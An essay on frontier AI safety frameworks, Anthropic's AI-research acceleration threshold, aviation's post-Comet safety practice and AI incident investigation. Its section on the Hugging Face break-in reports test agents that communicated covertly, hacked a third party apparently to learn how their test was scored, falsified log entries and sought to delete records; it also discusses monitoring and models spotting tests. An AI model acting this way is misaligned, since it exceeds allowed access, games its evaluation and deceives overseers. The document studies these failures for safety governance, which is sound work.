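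OpenAI would probably have slowed Astra after that summer's events even without a framework. But the framework seems to have influenced the form of the restriction, since OpenAI limited the abilities that had crossed the threshold and released the rest. OpenAI had already defined what counted as critical, so it did not have to do so during a crisis.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion in the same month, saying it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described in its August Risk Report. A framework can therefore support a decision either to continue or to slow down, and having one does not predict which a company will choose.

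### Models held back for other reasons

The US government was behind some of the best-known restrictions of 2026, including Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions are not evidence that the frameworks changed companies' decisions, since a company has to obey an export control whether or not it has a framework. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives complained about the government's case-by-case decisions and asked for clear rules.

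Anthropic described Model 2 in its August report but had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains as a routine part of research and never intends to release. By that account, Anthropic did not withhold the model because it was too dangerous to sell. The company also used it "heavily" for coding, for tasks the model carried out on its own, and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping such a model from customers does not protect anyone from what it might do inside the company.

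### When the target is out of reach

Karnofsky's main criticism of the old policy concerns the levels above 3. Staff generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers once models became capable enough. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

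The urgency behind the work on level 3 disappeared. Staff could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. The prospect of a costly pause also affected the assessments. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

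He concludes that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. He suggests that a runner in a five-kilometer race will finish faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record. Setting achievable goals is a sensible way to motivate people but a poor way to decide what is safe. An aviation authority keeps an aircraft on the ground until its wing can bear the required load, even if the manufacturer finds that requirement discouraging. Separating its own goals from its recommendations for the industry may lead Anthropic to work harder on those goals, but the company gives up the claim that meeting them is enough to make its models safe.

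Karnofsky says he does not believe any frontier developer will slow down significantly on its own because of its safety framework. If he is right, frameworks can change which safeguards a company builds, but not whether it goes ahead when those safeguards are inadequate.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met one of the most serious thresholds in its policy, for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up AI research. The threshold would be met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also be met if the company observed or expected AI progress at twice the fastest sustained pace it had seen without significant help from AI. In that second case, automation must be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring still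 greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. The ninefold gain that becomes 81-fold in the policy's example consists of threefold improvements in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the rest:

$$\frac{81}{3} = 27 = 3^3$$

Algorithms would then improve as much in one year as they normally do in three. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much research labor would have to speed up to produce such an improvement. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor must speed up by the square of the improvement, or $3^2 = 9$ times here. Cotra's range is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because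 each new improvement is harder to find than the last, and notes that Anthropic staff informally estimate a speedup of about twelve. She calls the figure very uncertain.

By then, METR had tried to measure the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

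Anthropic had set the threshold at a twofold acceleration in AI progress, but METR could not measure the acceleration precisely. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The low end of that range would mean progress had hardly accelerated, while the high end would be well past the threshold. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent the messier parts of research.

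Outsiders cannot check whether better evidence would narrow the range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does, though METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

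### Three filings and a system card

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

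A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and risks, had said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card's concerns one model and the other concerns the company's expected rate of progress. The policy is right to allow for expectations. Test scores reveal faster progress only after the research that caused it is over, so a company that waited for them would always act late.

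Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold had been a close call since the summer. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Using the private version, METR calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. Both statements are correct, but readers of the public version could not have known how close the figure was to two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in early November that it had.

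Meeting the threshold brings a list of planned work into effect. Anthropic says it will:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for threats from people or models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, using tools that examine their internal workings and tests designed to defeat its own auditing methods;
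- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounty programs together;
- publish the results in Risk Reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

None of these items requires Anthropic to pause. By Karnofsky's account, the policy Anthropic replaced in February would have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally if it crossed the highest threshold for AI research. Anthropic dropped that requirement less than nine months before it announced that AI had dramatically accelerated its research, or soon would. This is the clearest evidence against the reply from partial adoption, because the company dropped the requirement before anyone could see whether it would comply.

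Even some of the lesser duties may not have begun. Since the November 10 decision relied on future models, Anthropic could argue that no existing model triggers the policy's requirement for outside review. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so the one after August's is due by mid-February 2027. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

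Securities law may explain the disclosure just as well as the policy does. A company that sells shares in the United States can be liable if its prospectus misleads investors about something important. But the policy gave Anthropic a specific threshold to disclose, which a promise only to watch for rapid progress would not have done.

Commercial interest discourages any stronger response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as a plan to have AI accelerate AI research and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. On that reading, the threshold marks both a serious danger and the company's main business goal.

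### What employees believe

Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

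Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, had already described such doubts in September, when he said that more senior employees were more concerned. He told Fortune (2026) that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

A framework could help these employees by giving them an agreed standard to cite when they object. It could also let managers respond that the company has followed its procedure. Reports that employees are worried cannot show which happens more often. To find out, outsiders would need to see a company hold back a model its executives wanted to release, and learn which requirement caused it to do so.

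### Could half a framework be worse than none?

Partial adoption might do harm if it satisfied legislators who would otherwise have demanded more. Karnofsky hoped in 2023 that voluntary practices would become a floor for regulation. He has since found that policymakers are much more willing to require what AI companies already do than anything new. This helps when companies adopt a good practice early, but weak practices are likely to lead to weak laws. The SaferAI researchers found that several companies judge their risks relative to their competitors' risks, which could let standards slip across the industry.

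New York offers some support for this worry, since its legislators dropped a ban on unreasonably risky releases and accepted rules like California's. But the governor's opposition could have blocked the ban even if no framework had existed, and New York might then have had no law at all. California's law also penalizes companies for breaking promises they could previously break without penalty. The frameworks may have made modest laws easier to pass and strict ones harder, but it is unclear from the evidence which effect is larger.

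Bad definitions can spread in the same way. In the LessWrong discussion *how valuable are formalized frameworks for safety, risk assessment, etc*, a skeptic asked whether formal risk frameworks prevent failures in other industries or mostly produce paperwork that protects people from blame. A defender replied that such frameworks make it harder to win an argument by using one term for two things. The defender wrote that the AI safety community had used "risk threshold" both for a measured sign of danger, such as a test score, and for the amount of risk someone is willing to accept. According to the defender, this confusion became standard, proved impossible to correct in policy debates, and left the EU's code of practice flawed.

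The skeptic then asked for an example of a framework preventing such confusion in another industry. The defender had none, and argued instead that the concepts must be useful because nearly every industry has them. That is weak evidence, since industries may share terms because regulators require them or consultants sell them. More usefully, the defender suggested that if a test score is only one possible sign of danger, a company could also act on what happens in real use, for example by setting a limit on how many would-be bioterrorists get past its safeguards in a year.

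Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the kind of example the skeptic wanted, though it comes from AI. The policy defines "double the rate of progress" and explicitly distinguishes it from doubling researchers' productivity. Because of that definition, METR was able to work out that the reassuring phrase "less than a factor of 2" meant 1.97.

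## Can AI safety practice mature as aviation's did?

Defenders of the frameworks can also accept that AI safety practice is immature and ask for time. Aviation's rules were crude at first too, and engineers added to them as aircraft failed in ways nobody had planned for. The first frontier AI safety framework is three years old, whereas aviation has had most of a century. This reply works if AI companies can learn from failures as aircraft makers did.

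### How the Comet changed the rules

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952 with a valid British certificate. It flew so high that it needed a pressurized cabin, which swelled slightly on every climb and relaxed on every descent. Repeated stress can crack metal that would easily bear the same load once, a process called fatigue. De Havilland knew about fatigue and had tested a section of the cabin, which lasted for about 18,000 pressure cycles, more than the 10,000 flights the company planned for each aircraft.

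On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Engineers could not find the cause, so they reinforced about 60 suspect parts, and flights resumed on March 23. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. Britain then withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

Government investigators put the fuselage of a different Comet in a tank of water, then repeatedly pumped in more water and released it to imitate the pressure changes of flight. Because water barely compresses, the cabin would not explode when it failed, and the evidence would survive. This Comet had already made 1,230 pressurized flights, and its fuselage split at the corner of an escape-hatch window after another 1,830 simulated ones, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. It had lasted less than a third of its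 planned life. Salvage crews had recovered 70% of the Elba aircraft by the end of August, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, and its wreckage also showed fatigue.

De Havilland's own fatigue test had misled the company because engineers had already used the same section to check the cabin's strength. The high pressure in that check had stretched the metal around the windows and made it unusually resistant to fatigue, so the result did not apply to the aircraft that carried passengers. According to the personal website heltaher, a British rule of 1956 required manufacturers to test a complete fuselage that they had not used for any other strength test.

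Designers also moved from relying on estimates of how long the metal would last to trying to build structures that could still carry the load after one part had cracked, so that inspectors had time to find the damage. Later accidents exposed gaps in this approach. In 1969, an F-111 military jet lost a wing because of an undetected flaw, and engineers began to assume that new metal already contained flaws. In 1977, a Boeing 707 lost part of its tail, which drew attention to fatigue in older aircraft.

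### Half the risk every nine years

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety* (2024) how a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight has changed worldwide:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

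The risk fell by a factor of about 39, so it halved roughly every nine years. Accident inquiries explain only part of this, since airlines also gained more reliable engines, better navigation and flight simulators. If the risk from AI fell at the same pace, starting with the first framework in 2023, it would halve by about 2032.

Aviation could learn from the Comet crashes because the rest of the industry could carry on after them. Investigators had wreckage to examine, and they did not work for de Havilland. The Comet also changed slowly enough for the lessons to remain useful. The redesigned Comet 4 first carried passengers in October 1958, more than four years after the grounding, and was recognizably the same aircraft.

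### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI's closest equivalent to an airliner accident so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with its usual safeguards reduced. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

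OpenAI had missed earlier signs, as it acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. But the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Like the engineers who reinforced the Comet between its two crashes, OpenAI had fixed plausible faults without finding the cause. Within days, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

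OpenAI then invited outsiders to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, for six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in computing credits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own account.

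In some ways, the investigators had better evidence than the Comet's wreckage provided. They could read about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. But the agents could tamper with this evidence, a problem the Comet's investigators did not face. METR estimated that agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the records, though the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. Agents had also looked for ways to delete records, and METR could not rule out that some had succeeded.

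There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also couldn't run their own version of the tank test, because OpenAI had locked away the main model involved. OpenAI built a test based on the incident and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is useful evidence about a cause, but it comes from the manufacturer.

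The investigators differed most from aviation investigators in their powers. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, one of them added at OpenAI's request. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether similar incidents formed a pattern, or whether the planned repairs would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said that the unexplained redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stood by its findings.

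Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, according to the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*. The agency therefore does not need an airline's goodwill to investigate a crash. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB held a 33-hour hearing and finished its inquiry about a year after the collision. Its final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to an NTSB statement (2026).

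Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a similar federal body for serious AI incidents, with the power to demand documents and testimony. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), they pointed out that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face break-in had done so with OpenAI's consent.

### What OpenAI changed

In response to the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It began to require monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI expects anyone who receives one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within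 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Some of the lessons were specific. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. OpenAI therefore began training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task seems broken. It also estimated that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

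This is real learning, and it happened faster than it usually does in aviation. The NTSB had urged the FAA, including after a 2019 collision in Alaska, to require equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft, but the FAA did not require it. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*, the NTSB's chair said that this equipment would have prevented the 2025 collision.

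But speed also makes lessons go out of date sooner. Six days after publishing its account, OpenAI said it would soon release a new model, Astra. Investigators who take a year, as the NTSB did, could find that companies had already replaced the models they were studying. Lessons about a company's procedures, such as who can stop a test, are the most likely to last because procedures change more slowly than models.

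### Reports of failures that hurt nobody

An industry can learn from near misses with less loss of life than from disasters, provided it hears about them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential system for reporting such mistakes. The FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations.

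AI has much weaker incident reporting than aviation. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena examined the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They concluded that the Hugging Face break-in arguably fit none of the four. Because these laws mostly require reports only after someone has been hurt, they will give regulators little information that they could not get from the news.

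The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, would do better. Three of its four triggers for a report require no harm, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would also have a federal watchdog check each year whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) includes a warning that badly designed rules could discourage companies from volunteering information. Aviation addresses this problem by requiring accident investigations and protecting people who report mistakes.

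So far, the federal government has moved away from aviation's example. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration's new framework for overseeing powerful models had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by models before their release. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### When the first failure is final

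The main objection to waiting for AI safety to mature as aviation's did is that some failures would leave nobody able to learn from them. Aviation could survive any airliner crash and learn from it, but if a model helped someone release an engineered virus, or permanently escaped human control, an inquiry might come too late.

Suppose that a field needs to go through ten serious failures before it learns enough, and that each has an independent 5% chance of being beyond recovery. The chance of getting through all ten is

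$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Even if only 1% of serious failures were unrecoverable, the chance of at least one among the first ten would be almost 10%. Nobody knows the true percentage for AI, but it would have to be extremely small for learning from accidents to be safe.

Supporters of the reply can answer that recoverable failures will come first and give warning. The Hugging Face attack was one such failure, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". But Cotra, who helped investigate it, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it "might be the last one we get". Models that become better at hiding what they do could give fewer warnings as they become more dangerous.

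Nuclear engineers also have to learn without waiting for the worst case. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed reactor incidents, estimated the chance that each could have led to core damage, and recorded those for which the chance was at least one in a million. An AI regulator could try to do the same, but these estimates depend on models of how a reactor fails, and no one has comparable models for AI. METR's agreement with OpenAI also left out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which a regulator would have to estimate.

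Bloomfield and Rushby argue that making an everyday system somewhat more reliable is a different engineering problem from making one safe enough to prevent a catastrophe. Developers who "just try harder" with ordinary methods, or copy the best developer in the industry, will not solve the second problem. This suggests that a company could improve its tests every year and still not be on course to reach the reliability it needs.

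After the Comet, designers did more than make the cabin thicker and test it for longer, which would have left them dependent on estimating when it would crack. They also began to assume that it would crack and to limit the consequences. For AI, more red-teaming and more training against bad behavior would be the equivalent of a thicker cabin. Assuming that a model will sometimes misbehave, and restricting what it can reach when it does, would be closer to the designers' change in method.

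Bloomfield and Rushby recommend planning for what happens after something goes wrong. A system may work normally, develop an error, fail safely or cause a loss, and designers should consider how it could move between these states. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the agents' first known message and the day the company began to stop the tests, although its security team intervened once during that time. The new 30-minute rule addresses this delay. Preventing the agents' misbehavior altogether would be better, but OpenAI does not have to do that to keep an error from becoming a loss.

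### Is an aircraft the right comparison?

Unlike an airliner, which carries people between airports, a general-purpose model has no single use, and this affects what its developer can assess. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes traditional safety engineering as "downstream" because it examines a product in the setting where people will use it. Frontier AI developers mostly work "upstream", studying what a model can do and how to control it before anyone builds it into a product.

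The three researchers use the example of a humanoid robot to explain why context matters. In a care home, the robot might have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people at risk would probably be maintenance staff, who would need to disable it before starting work. Engineers have tried to assess components without a context, but McDermid and colleagues found this hard even for a car's electric motor, because designers can arrange motors and wheels in several ways. A language model can be used in vastly more arrangements.

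McDermid and colleagues also compare upstream test results with downstream targets. Jailbreaks sometimes succeed in tens of percent of attempts, while engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations. They argue that the importance of this gap depends on how people use the model, since a jailbroken chatbot that can only recommend films might be harmless.

McDermid and colleagues propose connecting the two kinds of work. A developer would describe the general ways its model can go wrong, such as performing badly in conditions unlike its training data. A carmaker using the model would then ask how these failures could arise on the road, for example whether French and German signs differ enough to cause errors. The developer's safety argument would become part of the carmaker's safety case. McDermid and colleagues say this would need more research, and that established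 methods cannot yet assess general-purpose AI. Carmakers are also struggling to keep their methods up to date with the simpler AI systems that recognize objects on the road.

Some upstream work still has value under Khlaaf and Myers West's stricter rule that assessors can judge only a specific system in a specific use. A developer who asks whether the public could use its chatbot to make a nerve agent has specified a product, its users and a harm. Assessors can examine that question without knowing every other use of the model.

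Adversaries also limit the comparison with aviation, whose one-in-a-billion target covers faults in the aircraft, not hijackings. People who want to cause harm adapt to safeguards, so past failure rates are less useful for predicting what they will do next. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines installed stronger cockpit doors. In 2015, a Germanwings copilot used such a door to lock out his captain, then flew the airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. For deliberate misuse, AI companies may have more to learn from nuclear plant security than from aircraft safety testing.

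A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, which metal cannot do. The Comet's test section is a partial parallel, since earlier testing had changed it. Investigators solved that problem by testing another fuselage, but a new copy of a model will detect the same clues.

These differences weaken the case for copying aviation's numerical targets and certification tests, but not the case for copying its institutions. An independent investigator, a protected way to report mistakes and a regulator who can refuse approval would be useful even if nobody could predict how a model will behave. Drug regulators, for example, approve some drugs that work in ways scientists do not fully understand, but they require trials for a stated use and can withdraw a drug afterward.

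### Giving the frameworks more substance

Several researchers have tried to connect the companies' policies to established risk management. The most concrete plan is *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues. Most of them worked at SaferAI, which later scored the companies' frameworks. They want a developer to start with a risk tolerance, preferably set by a regulator, and derive two kinds of threshold from it. One applies to signs of danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and the other to signs that safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they stop. If a model reaches the first threshold, its safeguards must meet the second.

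An invented example shows how these fit together. Suppose the tolerance is one successful attack in 100 years, or 0.01 a year. Experts estimate that a model with a certain test score would enable two successful attacks a year without safeguards. The safeguards may then miss at most

$$\frac{0.01}{2} = 0.5\%$$

of them. If a better model would enable ten attacks a year, its safeguards may miss only 0.1%. Once a company has chosen any two of the tolerance, the danger threshold and the safeguard threshold, it can work out the third. It could no longer raise one without anyone noticing the effect on the others.

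The weak point is the estimate of two attacks a year. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts, supported by measurements, but experts have little experience of such attacks. Even so, the method would make the guess explicit, and a later incident could prove it wrong. Campos and colleagues also recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, when a company has less reason to hurry.

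In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards and found that each could be improved by drawing on the other. The general standards they examined did not explicitly require companies to report serious incidents, rarely mentioned outside testing, and were usually reviewed only every five years. The frameworks did better on these points but seldom linked their thresholds to how likely or severe a harm would be, so it was unclear whether a "High" model in one area posed as much risk as a "High" model in another.

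Ziosi and colleagues also noticed that OpenAI and Meta limited their frameworks to harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable", among other conditions. Those harms deserve priority, but the aviation industry learned mainly from failures it could correct. A company that manages only irreversible risks under its framework may pay too little attention to smaller failures, from which it could learn how to avoid irreversible ones.

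*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) lists problems that remain unsolved in each main part of the risk management process. A young discipline can reasonably have such problems, provided companies do not describe it as mature.

### Signs to watch for

Outsiders can look for evidence of whether AI safety practice is maturing or decaying:

| Area | Maturing | Decaying |
|---|---|---|
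| Investigations | An investigator with legal powers examines a serious incident | Companies allow fewer questions or redact more |
| Reporting | Companies report near misses, and competitors change their practices | The public learns of incidents from victims or leaks |
| Thresholds | Companies tie them to likelihood and severity before testing a model | Companies loosen them as models approach |
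| Repairs | Outsiders recreate an old failure and confirm that new safeguards stop it | Only the company checks its own repairs |
| Repeat failures | A known cause stops producing incidents | The same cause produces another incident after a supposed repair |

The record in 2026 is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both voluntarily let in outside evaluators. But Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same year it met its threshold for AI research. Arnold and Llerena noted that agents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had also hacked third parties in separate incidents.

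Repeat failures are probably the most informative of these signs, because a company cannot remove them by rewriting its policy. But someone has to count them, and no US agency yet has both the mandate and the expertise to do so.
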